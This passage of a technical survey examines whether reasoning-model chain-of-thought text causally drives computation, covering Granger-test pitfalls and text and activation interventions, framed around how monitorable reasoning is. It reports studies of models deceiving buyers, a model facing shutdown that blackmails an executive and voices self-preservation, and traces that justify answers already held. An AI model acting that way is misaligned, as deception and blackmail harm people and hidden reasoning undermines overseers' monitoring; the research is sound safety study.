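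The models Kudo and colleagues studied date from 2024, so researchers would need to check for text-dependence again in each new model, probably on problems with more steps that depend on earlier ones.

OpenAI did not measure how often models have early answers or how often they stick to them. A model that can answer without writing may still use what it writes. OpenAI treats this ability, along with the model's control over what appears in its reasoning trace, as an imperfect indicator of how hard the model is to monitor through its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. OpenAI expects both the ability and the control to make more capable models harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the institute's own tests of models before release, likewise concludes that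 several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

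## Measurement and modelling errors that create or hide precedence

The probes that reveal early answers and the labels that represent the text are both sometimes wrong. These errors, and the analyst's choices in preparing the two series, can make one series appear to lead the other when there is no influence between them, or can hide a real influence.

### Unequal noise

Let S be a slow internal state of the model, such as how settled it is on an answer. From one sentence to the next it follows

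S(t) = 0.9 S(t−1) + e(t)

and has variance 1, so the disturbance e has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A text feature records S exactly. A probe records S plus independent noise of variance 1, where the noise is anything else in the activations that moves the probe's reading. Neither record affects S or the other record.

With one lag, the probe's own past leaves an error variance of

2 − 0.9² / 2 = 1.595

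The text supplies S(t−1) exactly, so adding it leaves only the new disturbance and the probe's noise:

0.19 + 1 = 1.19

Geweke's measure from text to activations is ln(1.595 / 1.19) ≈ 0.293. In a trace of 144 sentences, the F-statistic would be about 48, against a 5% threshold of 3.9. The measure from activations to text is zero, because the text's own past already reveals S(t−1) and the probe adds nothing. The analyst would therefore see a strong one-way link.

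Adding lags removes only part of the false link, because averaging over many past probe readings can cancel some of the noise but not all of it. Even with unlimited lags, the forecast error variance is 1 + √0.19 ≈ 1.436 and the measure is about 0.188. Cutting the probe's noise variance from 1 to 0.1 would lower that measure only to 0.181, and cutting it to 0.01 would still leave 0.038.

The less noisy record appears to lead. If the probe were exact and the text labels noisy, the test would find a link from activations to text. If both records had noise of variance 1, it would find a link of about 0.055 in each direction. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2018), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors‐In‐Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling*, prove more generally that noise can create a false link only if it affects the series being predicted.

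Noise can also make a real influence appear to run in the opposite direction. In *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007) simulated one series driving another, then added noise to the driver. The noise had slightly more variance than the driver. The test missed the real influence and showed the driven series leading instead. The same could happen if text did influence a probe but the analyst's sentence labels were unreliable.

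Noise in all the series may mainly hide real links. Elvira also tested the five-series chain with every series recorded, a weight of 0.6 on each link and 500 time points. Without noise, the Granger test found every link. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2, the estimated weights shrank to between 0.13 and 0.19 and the test found only 38% of the links. GraphEM, which models the noise, found every real link, but 69% of the links it reported were false.

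Other corrections need information that probes rarely provide. *Vector Autoregressive Models With Measurement Errors for Testing Granger Causality* (Patriota, Sato and Blas Achic, 2009) develops a test that keeps false positives close to the intended rate, but the analyst has to know the variance of the noise. A variable like "how settled the model is" has no true value against which to measure a probe's errors. Nalatore and colleagues instead estimate the noise and the clean series together, which restored the correct direction in their simulations. Their method assumes that the noise at each time point is independent of earlier noise, but a probe's errors probably last for many tokens, since much of what the activations encode changes slowly.

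### Grouping, skipping and smoothing

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* distinguishes temporal aggregation, such as taking weekly averages of a daily process, from subsampling, such as measuring it once a week. Analysts of reasoning traces aggregate when they average over the tokens in a sentence, and subsample when they run a probe only at every tenth token.

Averaging can hide nearly all of a fast influence. If each token carries an independent random value and the probe at each token copies the previous token's value, the text predicts the probe perfectly, token by token. But suppose we average both series over sentences of 29 tokens, about the mean length in the traces Bogdan and colleagues collected. Then 28 of the 29 values in each probe average come from text in the same sentence. A standard Granger test leaves that text out and uses only earlier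 sentences. With one lag, the past text reduces the error variance by only 1.8%, and a test on a single trace of 144 sentences would miss the influence more often than not.

Aggregation can also create false links. Anderson and colleagues cite a process in which influence runs one way but appears to run both ways after aggregation. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) suggests applying methods designed for same-step relationships to aggregated data. In reasoning traces, the analyst can often avoid the problem by reading the probe at the last token of each sentence. The sentence's words then come before the reading and can be used in the forecast, although the probe may only be detecting those words.

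Skipping time points changes which links appear direct. In Elvira's chain, each series also keeps 0.2 of its previous value. If an analyst records only every second time point, the weight from each series to the next falls from 0.6 to 0.24. A new weight of 0.36 appears from each series to the one two places along, so the strongest apparent links are between series that have no direct link. In more complicated systems, skipping can create a link in a direction where there was no influence at all, as Anderson and colleagues show with an example that keeps every second observation.

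Smoothing is a form of filtering, and the main risk here is that it delays the series. In another example from Anderson and colleagues, one series drives a second after two steps. If a filter delays the first by three steps, the second appears to lead it by one step. Similarly, if activations shape the text two sentences later but the analyst's probe series lags by three sentences, the activations could seem to follow the text. A trailing average has a similar effect when the forecast uses only a few lags.

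A filter that mixes the two series can create a spurious link between them. The probe that Boppana and colleagues used draws on activations from the whole trace so far, and those activations encode the earlier words. Its readings may therefore depend on earlier text whether or not the model still uses that text. Filtering can also cancel a real link, but only an unlikely combination of weights would cancel it exactly.

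### Trends, distant text and too many features

Probe confidence often rises during a trace, and concluding phrases become more common towards the end. Both series imperfectly track position in the trace, like the noisy records of S in the earlier example, so each can help predict the other without influencing it. Adding position to both forecasts, or subtracting the average curve across traces, reduces this false precedence. But if the written steps cause the rise in confidence, either correction also removes part of a real effect.

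Attention creates the opposite problem, because a model can use a number that it wrote 3,000 tokens, or roughly 100 sentences, earlier. A forecast with 100 lags of both series has 201 parameters, but a trace of 144 sentences leaves only 44 points to estimate them. Pooling traces provides more data, but the distance between a number and its later use varies, so the effect is spread over many lags and is easy to miss. The analyst can carry old information forward to the latest time point by redefining the text series, for example as the value that the trace has most recently given for B.

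Using too few lags can produce false links as well as hide real ones, because the weights on the included lags absorb the effects of the omitted ones. Elvira simulated five noisy series whose true dynamics had nine weights. A three-lag regression on 200,000 time points gave 50 weights, and the lasso still kept 25.

An ordinary regression with more features than time points can fit a trace perfectly but fail to predict new data. This overfitting looks like precedence when the features represent the text, while extra activations included in both forecasts can hide a real influence of the text.

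Even with unlimited data, extra activations make the text's contribution look smaller. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* derives the size of this reduction for a linear system with two series and one lag:

Granger measure = direct response × (1 − ρ²)

Here the Granger measure is the proportional increase in error variance when the forecaster leaves out the source. The direct response is the variance that the source contributes to the target at the next step, divided by the variance of the target's noise. If the two series have a correlation of 0.9, the Granger measure is only 19% of the direct response. In brain scans of ten people, the Granger measure was 39.4% below the direct response when the forecast included only the target region's past, and 73.0% below it when the forecast also included all the other regions. Activations encode the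 text in detail, so the reduction could be larger for reasoning traces.

Running many tests makes false positives almost certain. Testing eight sentence categories against one probe in each of 42 layers takes 336 tests, and about 17 would pass the 5% threshold by chance if the text had no influence. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00015. This controls false positives but makes weak effects harder to find, especially when the tests are strongly correlated because neighbouring layers give nearly the same result. The number of tests also includes those run with lag lengths and labelling schemes that the analyst tried and dropped.

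### A dispute in neuroscience

Some of these problems are estimation errors that better software can fix. In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger methods, arguing that the estimates were unreliable and that even accurate ones were a poor guide to mechanism. Neuroscientists then disagreed about which of the problems better software could fix.

The first objection was to fitting the two forecasts separately, as in the earlier F-test for doubt sentences. A model with a few lags may describe all the series together exactly, while a model of only some of the series needs infinitely many. Stokes and Purdon demonstrated this with three oscillating series in which the first drives the second and the second drives the third. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, ran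 the simulation 100 times and confirmed the problem. The estimates were strongly biased with three lags and varied widely with 20.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, describe an existing solution, which is to fit only the full model and derive the smaller forecast from it mathematically. They applied one such method, based on a state-space model, to 10,000 simulated recordings of the same system, and the excess bias and variance disappeared. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, had already accepted that a single fit solves the problem and said that they had not known of the earlier papers on it. They added that many analysts still fit the two models separately.

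In the noise example, the text and probe together need only one lag, but the probe alone needs unlimited lags, so separate one-lag fits give 0.293. The single-fit repair would give the correct value of 0.188. This value accurately measures how much the text improves the forecast, even though the text has no effect on the probe. Barnett and colleagues list noise, sampling rates, aggregation, changing statistics, nonlinearity and outside influences among the remaining challenges.

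Stokes and Purdon's objection about mechanism, that the Granger measure ignores the receiving series' own dynamics, is harder to settle with software. Suppose written doubt lowers a probe's score by the same amount in two models. In one, the effect is gone by the next sentence. In the other, nine-tenths of it carries over from each sentence to the next, so the total effect over later sentences is ten times as large. With unlimited lags, the Granger measure is the same for both models.

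Faes and colleagues consider this property reasonable. Barnett and colleagues reply that the method measures directed information flow and was never meant to identify mechanisms. Stokes and Purdon answer that researchers will tend to interpret information flow as mechanism anyway. Whether reasoning text drives computation is a question about mechanism, so both positions count against using the test to settle it.

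### Checks on a result

A careful study would compare the forecasts on held-out prompts to rule out overfitting as the explanation for a positive result. Holding out whole prompts is safer than holding out individual traces, because traces from one prompt share a question and usually an answer. This comparison would not rule out a false link due to noise or a common cause, since such a link should appear on new prompts too.

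Shuffling the sentence labels within each trace and repeating the test many times shows the scores the test produces when the order of the text carries no information. This can expose an upward-biased estimator, or a search over so many features that one always scores well. It does not protect against slow shared changes, because shuffling destroys them. In the noise example, the shuffled text would score close to zero, so the false link would look convincing.

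A stricter comparison is to swap text between traces, pairing each probe series with the text of another trace. Aligning the two by relative position preserves the usual progression from planning to conclusion. If the swapped text predicts the probe as well as the original did, the link comes from position or from other features the traces share. Swapping between runs of the same prompt also controls for the question and for any answer the model settled on before writing. The check cannot rule out a state like S that develops differently in each run.

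Time reversal can detect the false link in the noise example. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) calculates a net score, the Granger measure in one direction minus the measure in the other, and then recalculates it with both series running backwards. The paper proves that the net score falls under reversal when influence runs one way between two linear series with uncorrelated errors. In the noise example, the text and the probe are correlated equally strongly whichever comes first, so reversal leaves the scores exactly the same. The analyst can reject the link because the net score does not fall. In simulations with noise but no real influence, this method produced almost no false positives.

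Time-reversed testing did produce false links when a hidden series drove both of the recorded ones. If an early answer shows up in the text two sentences before the probe can detect it, the text record really does come first, so reversing the series will not expose the false link. The proof for time reversal also doesn't cover influence in both directions, which we expect between text and activations.

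A negative result should be checked with a planted signal. The analyst adds a small, known influence of the text to the probe series and finds the weakest one that the test reliably detects, much as Han and colleagues added an answer vector to check their probe. It is best to plant the influence token by token, before any averaging or smoothing, so that the check covers those steps too. If the test misses a planted effect of plausible size, its failure to find a natural one is little evidence that none exists. Detecting the planted effect shows only that the test can detect influences of that kind. A test that detects a steady effect from the previous sentence may still miss the effect of a single number that the model uses 100 sentences later.

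## Interventions on the reasoning text

A researcher's edit to a trace comes from outside the model, so a hidden early answer can't explain why the edited text and the later activations agree. This removes the main obstacle to a causal reading of a Granger test. What the experiment measures depends on which parts of the trace the researcher changes or keeps, and on whether the model writes more before it answers.

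### Truncation, planted mistakes and paraphrase

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed several designs that researchers still use. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

The researchers cut each trace after a chosen sentence, kept the question and the earlier sentences unchanged, and asked the model to answer immediately. They then checked whether this answer matched the one it gave after the complete trace. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the answers differed less than 10% of the time.

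To plant a mistake, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence, deleted everything after it and let the original model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Averaged over positions in the trace, planted mistakes changed about 52% of answers on AQuA and 7% on the easiest science questions. The true rates could be slightly higher, because up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake.

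For the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the beginning of the trace and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against useful information being hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with dots, which gave the model the same number of positions to compute at but no reasoning to use. This did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone does not seem to explain why reasoning helped.

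A trace can influence answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy was 42% without a trace and 43% with one, yet truncating the trace changed answers more often than on any other task except AQuA. The traces must have corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong.

### Effects through later text

Suppose a model writes the trace "B = 2 + 3, so B = 5; A = 1 + B, so A = 6" and answers with the last number it has written. If an experimenter changes the 5 to a 7 and keeps the rest, the model still answers 6. If the experimenter also deletes everything after the 7 and lets the model continue, it writes "A = 8" and answers 8. The written value of B therefore affects the answer only through the later text.

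Let X be the written value of B, L the text after it and A the answer. Then

total effect = E[A | do(X = 7)] − E[A | do(X = 5)] = 8 − 6 = 2

direct effect = E[A | do(X = 7, L = original)] − E[A | do(X = 5, L = original)] = 6 − 6 = 0

For the total effect, the model writes L afresh after each edit. The common designs differ mainly in how they treat L:

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What it measures |
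|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate and force an answer | All text after a chosen point disappears | Question and earlier text | Whether the missing text alters the answer |
| Edit a step and force an answer | One step; later text disappears | Question and earlier text | Effect on the answer the model would give at that point |
| Edit a step and keep the rest | One step | All other text | Direct effect |
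| Edit a step and let the model continue | One step, then whatever the model writes | Question and earlier text | Total effect |
| Resample | The step and everything after it | Question and earlier text | Total effect, compared with steps the model might have written |

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates direct effects between reasoning steps by removing one sentence at a time, keeping the others, and recalculating the probability the model gives to each later sentence. The model generates no new text, so the method takes little compute. It can show which earlier sentences made a given sentence likely, but not what the model would have written without them.

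The design that Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* leaves out later text altogether. They add small random offsets to the numbers in one step, ask for the answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer that the full trace gave. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

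TTS = ½ (|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

Suppose altering a self-check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when those steps are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The larger drop shows that the model can use the self-check, even though the self-check has little effect in the original trace.

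Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed.

But a step can be decorative by this measure and still determine the answer. Bogdan and colleagues describe a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, which is wrong. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. When the researchers let the model continue from each point, accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion. The True-Thinking Score also uses immediate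 answers, so it would probably miss such a sentence too. Pruning a finished trace has a similar weakness, because deleting a plan leaves its results in the text.

Across all 20 of their traces, too, calculations had the largest effects on forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of uncertainty had the largest effects when the model could continue reasoning.

### Sampling as a randomised experiment

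Suppose we fix the text up to some point, h, and run the model from there many times. The activations at that point are the same in every run, and so are the probabilities of the next token. Which token the model writes depends only on the sampler's random number, which is unrelated to anything else that could affect the answer. So for any two tokens a and b that the sampler might draw,

E[Y | do(a), h] − E[Y | do(b), h] = E[Y | a, h] − E[Y | b, h]

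Here Y is any later outcome, such as whether the answer is right or a probe's output 50 tokens later. The left side is a causal effect, and the right side is a difference between two averages that we can calculate from the runs.

Suppose the next token is "Wait" with probability 0.3, and 120 of 400 continuations begin with it. If 90 of those 120 reach the right answer, compared with 140 of the other 280, writing "Wait" at this point raises accuracy by an estimated 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The standard error is about 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate includes the effects that "Wait" has through later text.

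A Granger test also exploits variation in what models write, but the traces it compares usually have different histories. Suppose that a model writes "Wait" 80% of the time on a hard problem and 20% of the time on an easy one. It gets the hard problem right 30% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, whether or not it writes "Wait". With equal numbers of traces from each problem, accuracy is

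with "Wait": 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

without "Wait": 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

The word seems harmful, although it has no effect on either problem. A Granger test avoids this error only if its other variables account for the difference between the problems. Holding the text fixed accounts for every such difference automatically.

The analyst can also use stored traces that don't share a prefix, if the software saved the probability of each draw. Each trace is weighted by one divided by the probability of the choice it contains. In the example, this gives the two problems equal weight in both groups, and accuracy becomes 0.60 with or without "Wait". A language model calculates these probabilities exactly, whereas medical researchers must estimate them when they analyse treatments that doctors chose. The method works poorly when one choice is very rare, because a few traces then receive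 very large weights.

Rare tokens are less of a problem for someone who can run the model. If the model writes the same digit 999 times in 1,000, the ideal Granger score is near zero, but an experimenter can insert a different digit and generate as many continuations as needed. Given the same text, the model computes the same activations whether the sampler or the experimenter chose the digit.

### Resampling whole sentences

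A sentence is a series of random draws, so the same argument applies to it. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They measured how far apart the two distributions of final answers were. They chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, since resampling can reveal little when nearly every run ends the same way.

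Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied this approach to deception. They built five scenarios that reward deception without instructing the model to deceive. In one, the model sells a used car with defects that it knows about and the buyer does not. For each trace, they fixed the first k sentences, generated 50 continuations and recorded p(k), the share that ended in deception. If one more sentence raised p(k) by more than 0.3, they called it a deceptive commitment juncture.

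The standard error of the difference between two such shares is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.1, so the threshold is at least three standard errors. Chance would produce a rise that large about once in 740 comparisons. With 14 or 15 tested points per trace, about 2% of traces would contain a false juncture, perhaps somewhat more because the search concentrates on large jumps. The researchers found junctures in 16.0% of deceptive traces from GPT-OSS-20B and 58.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The first juncture came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the trace, depending on the model. In the other deceptive traces, the share presumably rose in smaller steps or was high from the start.

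A sentence that announces a settled decision produces no jump, because nearly all continuations already lead to that decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which was deciding whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that described an applicant as overqualified had some of the strongest effects. Someone trying to change the decision would therefore do better to target those descriptions, even though the announcement is more useful for predicting it.

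Resampling estimates the effect of a whole sentence and does not isolate the effect of one idea within it. A sentence that expresses doubt may also repeat a number or propose a new method, and any of these could cause the effect.

### Where an answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated traces after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. Confidence usually rose in one large jump, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across four benchmarks, the boundary came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures exclude the clearest cases of early answers, because the researchers dropped traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

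Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME. When they altered a fifth of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after. When they altered half, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. They conclude that text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. That conclusion is too strong, because altering half the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is also uneven, because the model still had an intact derivation before the boundary when they altered the later text, but they removed everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier text.

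Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, relied mainly on activations to judge when a model had settled on an answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, they converted the activations at each step into token probabilities, as the model itself does after its last layer. They treated the answer as settled when the correct one had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the trace had stated it yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the 168,302 mismatches that their detectors flagged, 58.0% came after the reading from the activations had stabilised. This figure is a share of the flagged mismatches, not of all reasoning.

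Li, Yang and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but they leave open whether the steps contribute to the computation in ways their reading can't detect. They report that the settled answer never changed during such a step, which follows almost directly from selecting steps where the reading barely moves. Replacing the text of these steps was a better test, and it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

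Whether an answer looks settled also depends on whether the researcher knows how the trace ends. Scalena and colleagues located the boundary using complete traces and the answers they led to. *VERS* (2026) uses only the text so far and treats an answer as settled when four forced answers in a row agree. On 387 questions, this happened after a median of about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue to reason. The later text therefore corrected many answers that had looked settled.

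Later text can also lead a model from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares two groups of 12 truncated traces, all of which gave the right answer when the model was forced to answer at the cut. In the group whose original traces had gone on to a wrong answer, 48 of 96 new continuations were right, compared with 94 of 96 in the group whose original traces had gone on to a right one.

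### Text the model would not write

Truncation and editing can both produce text that the model would never write, and its response to such text may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) screen out the strangest edits. They accept an altered step only if it changes the length by at most two tokens and keeps the model's perplexity within a set limit, which is 1.5 times the original on arithmetic problems. Then they remove the rest of the trace and measure how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the strongest alternative.

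On a logic task, altering a step increased this lead by an average of 52.5% in Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the problems. An edit that changes the model's confidence this much has clearly affected its output, but Ye and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that the model doesn't depend on the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues avoid this issue by ignoring the direction of the change.

Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. At selected points in the trace, they inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in another context, had effects close to zero. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These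 had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

This suggests that experiments with handwritten edits can badly underestimate the influence of text. But part of the difference may come from content. A sentence of doubt that the model writes in context may also mention a specific alternative to blackmail, whereas a handwritten one expresses only doubt. The researchers used a similarity score to match sentences by meaning, which would not remove all such differences.

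### Repaired mistakes and returning ideas

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in mathematics. At five points in each trace, they made changes such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then generated eight continuations, and in most cases the majority still reached the right answer.

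A mistake that the model corrects still changes what it writes next, but researchers miss this effect if they record only the final answer. After one invented fact, the continuation began "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Expressions of doubt rose above their usual 15.3% of sentences after such edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Invented facts also made traces longer, by about 15% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 392% for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

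Paraphrasing instead reduced doubt, to 7.6% of the sentences that followed. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, and for several models an early paraphrase shortened the trace by about 60%. The paraphrases had apparently removed the hedges and self-corrections, and the models continued in the more confident style. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that the original wording contained a hidden code.

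A model may also restore an idea that the experimenter has removed. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever similar content reappeared, and counted the attempts needed to remove it. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome. Plans to use the executive's secret had larger effects once they were gone from the whole trace. This comparison is less secure than a simple resampling experiment because it uses only runs in which the idea never returned. Those runs may differ in other ways. For example, the model may already have switched to a different strategy.

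### Three-digit addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger’s CoT* that editing a model's reasoning text can change the mechanism the edit is supposed to measure. They gave 256 addition problems to GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning traces in a standard format. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and adds these to 111 in turn, giving 511, 541 and 546. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first sum and at the start of the second.

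The researchers changed a digit in one of the inputs to a step, such as turning the second 511 into 611. A model that relied on the written number would produce 641. Across the tested steps, the next number followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it followed the edit about half the time.

The researchers also let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the mistake, and in 3.3% it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. In 10.0% it added a step that made the wrong number look intentional and still reached the right sum. In 13.3% it reasoned with the wrong number but gave the right answer. In the last two groups, the model seems to have been justifying an answer it already had. The open corrections are ambiguous because the model could have found the mistake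 either by redoing the step or by comparing it with a sum it had already worked out.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the edit itself made the model rely less on the text. For one of the addition steps, the model followed the edit 21.1% of the time. When they made the model use attention weights recorded from 20 other problems without edits, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With weights from problems with edits, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the weights did not by itself cause the increase. The model also followed the edit more often when they swapped in the edited number's activations at the middle layers, after the early layers had processed the original text.

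Kang and colleagues infer that the model may depend on the written number in ordinary runs and switch to another route when it detects a conflict. One could also describe this as a single mechanism that uses the written number if it fits the rest of the text and recalculates if it doesn't. Either way, 21.1% correctly measures the effect of this edit but may greatly understate how much the model relies on the number in ordinary runs. The edit also left the correct 511 just before the altered copy, so the model had an easy way to recover.

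Resampling avoids planting a contradiction, but it helps little with this problem because GPT-OSS-20B would almost never write 611 there by itself, leaving no natural alternatives to compare. Resampling generally works best at points where the model could plausibly continue in several ways. Testing a step that the model is nearly certain to write still requires an artificial edit.

Another option is to move natural text between prompts. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They took traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed the first few sentences of each after the same question without the hint. They generated 100 continuations, then repeated this with progressively more of the trace. The share that gave the hinted answer rose as they included more sentences,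 usually gradually. Since the new prompt did not contain the hint, the hint could only have influenced the answer through the transplanted text. The text was also natural enough that the model did not immediately backtrack. The experiment used one hand-picked trace for each of 40 questions on which the hint was known to work, so it shows that text can carry such an influence but not how often it does.

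## Interventions on the activations

Editing a written step can show that it affects the answer, but not how it does so, because the model recomputes everything after the edit. An edit may also introduce a contradiction, as in the three-digit addition traces, and so change the process under study. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead change the activations without changing the text. They can replace activations, add to them, or stop later positions from attending to them.

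### Patching, steering and masking

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a procedure with two prompts and three forward passes, each of which runs a text through all the layers. In the first pass, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter records the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the second prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the vector recorded in the first pass. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

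The same method can test a written number. The experimenter runs the model on two copies of the arithmetic trace that are the same until one digit, where one reads "B = 7" and the other "B = 5". All activations before the digit are identical, and the vectors at the digit's position differ only because of the digit. If the model has an early answer of 6, both runs contain it. So if the experimenter puts the vector for the 7 into the run that reads 5, and the model then writes 8, the written digit affects the later calculation through that vector. A patch between a run with a trace and a run without one doesn't isolate the digit's effect, because the two runs differ in many other ways.

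Steering, which Cox and colleagues used to push answers towards yes or no, can also test for a path from the reasoning text to later computation. The experimenter steers only at the tokens of one reasoning step, then checks whether anything changes at later, unsteered positions. Each test covers only one direction in activation space, so finding no change may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong direction.

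Masking zeroes the attention weights from later positions to chosen earlier ones. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so if the experimenter masks the chosen positions at every layer and for every later position, nothing at them can influence the rest of the run. Most experiments mask them for only one later position or in a band of layers, so information can still pass through the other later positions or layers.

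Masking or patching a reasoning token also affects whatever the model has computed there, so Kudo and colleagues' patches could not fully separate the written words from the computation around them. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that patching only the whitespace tokens restored 11.4% of a change in the output probabilities of Gemma-4-E4B. Whitespace tokens have almost no content of their own, so the effect presumably came from information that the model had gathered there. Across the paper's comparisons, patching the chosen tokens had about 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

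### Total, direct and mediated effects

The total and direct effects of a written value can also be defined with an activation, instead of later text, as the intermediate step. Suppose a written sentence supports "yes" in one run and "no" in another. Let M be the vector at the full stop that ends the sentence. Other routes bypass M, since later positions can also attend to the sentence's words. The experimenter measures the model's score for "yes" in four runs:

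| Written sentence | Source of M | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports yes | Same run | 10 |
| Supports no | Same run | 0 |
| Supports yes | Run that supports no | 9 |
| Supports no | Run that supports yes | 8 |

The effects are

total effect = 10 − 0 = 10

direct effect, with M held at its "no" value = 9 − 0 = 9

mediated effect, when the patch removes M's support for yes = 10 − 9 = 1

mediated effect, when the patch supplies M's support for yes = 8 − 0 = 8

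The two mediated effects differ so much because either route is almost sufficient by itself. Removing one has little effect while the other is intact. If the model needed both routes, removing either one would have a large effect, and supplying M alone would have little.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between these two figures the interaction, here 1 − 8 = −7. They prove that it is small when the two inputs produce similar activations or the later computation is close to linear. Their tests on attention heads fit this result. For prompts that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, ranking the heads by removal and by supply gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For less similar prompts, in a task about completing a sentence with the right name, the correlation was as low as 0.15.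 Changing one digit in a trace is probably like changing the noun, while comparing a run that has a trace with one that doesn't is closer to the name task.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared runs with and without a trace. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run that had no trace. They then measured D_r, the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the trace and called the average fall D_c. If a patch raised the probability, they counted the fall as zero. The CoT Mediation Index for the layer is

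CMI = max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c)

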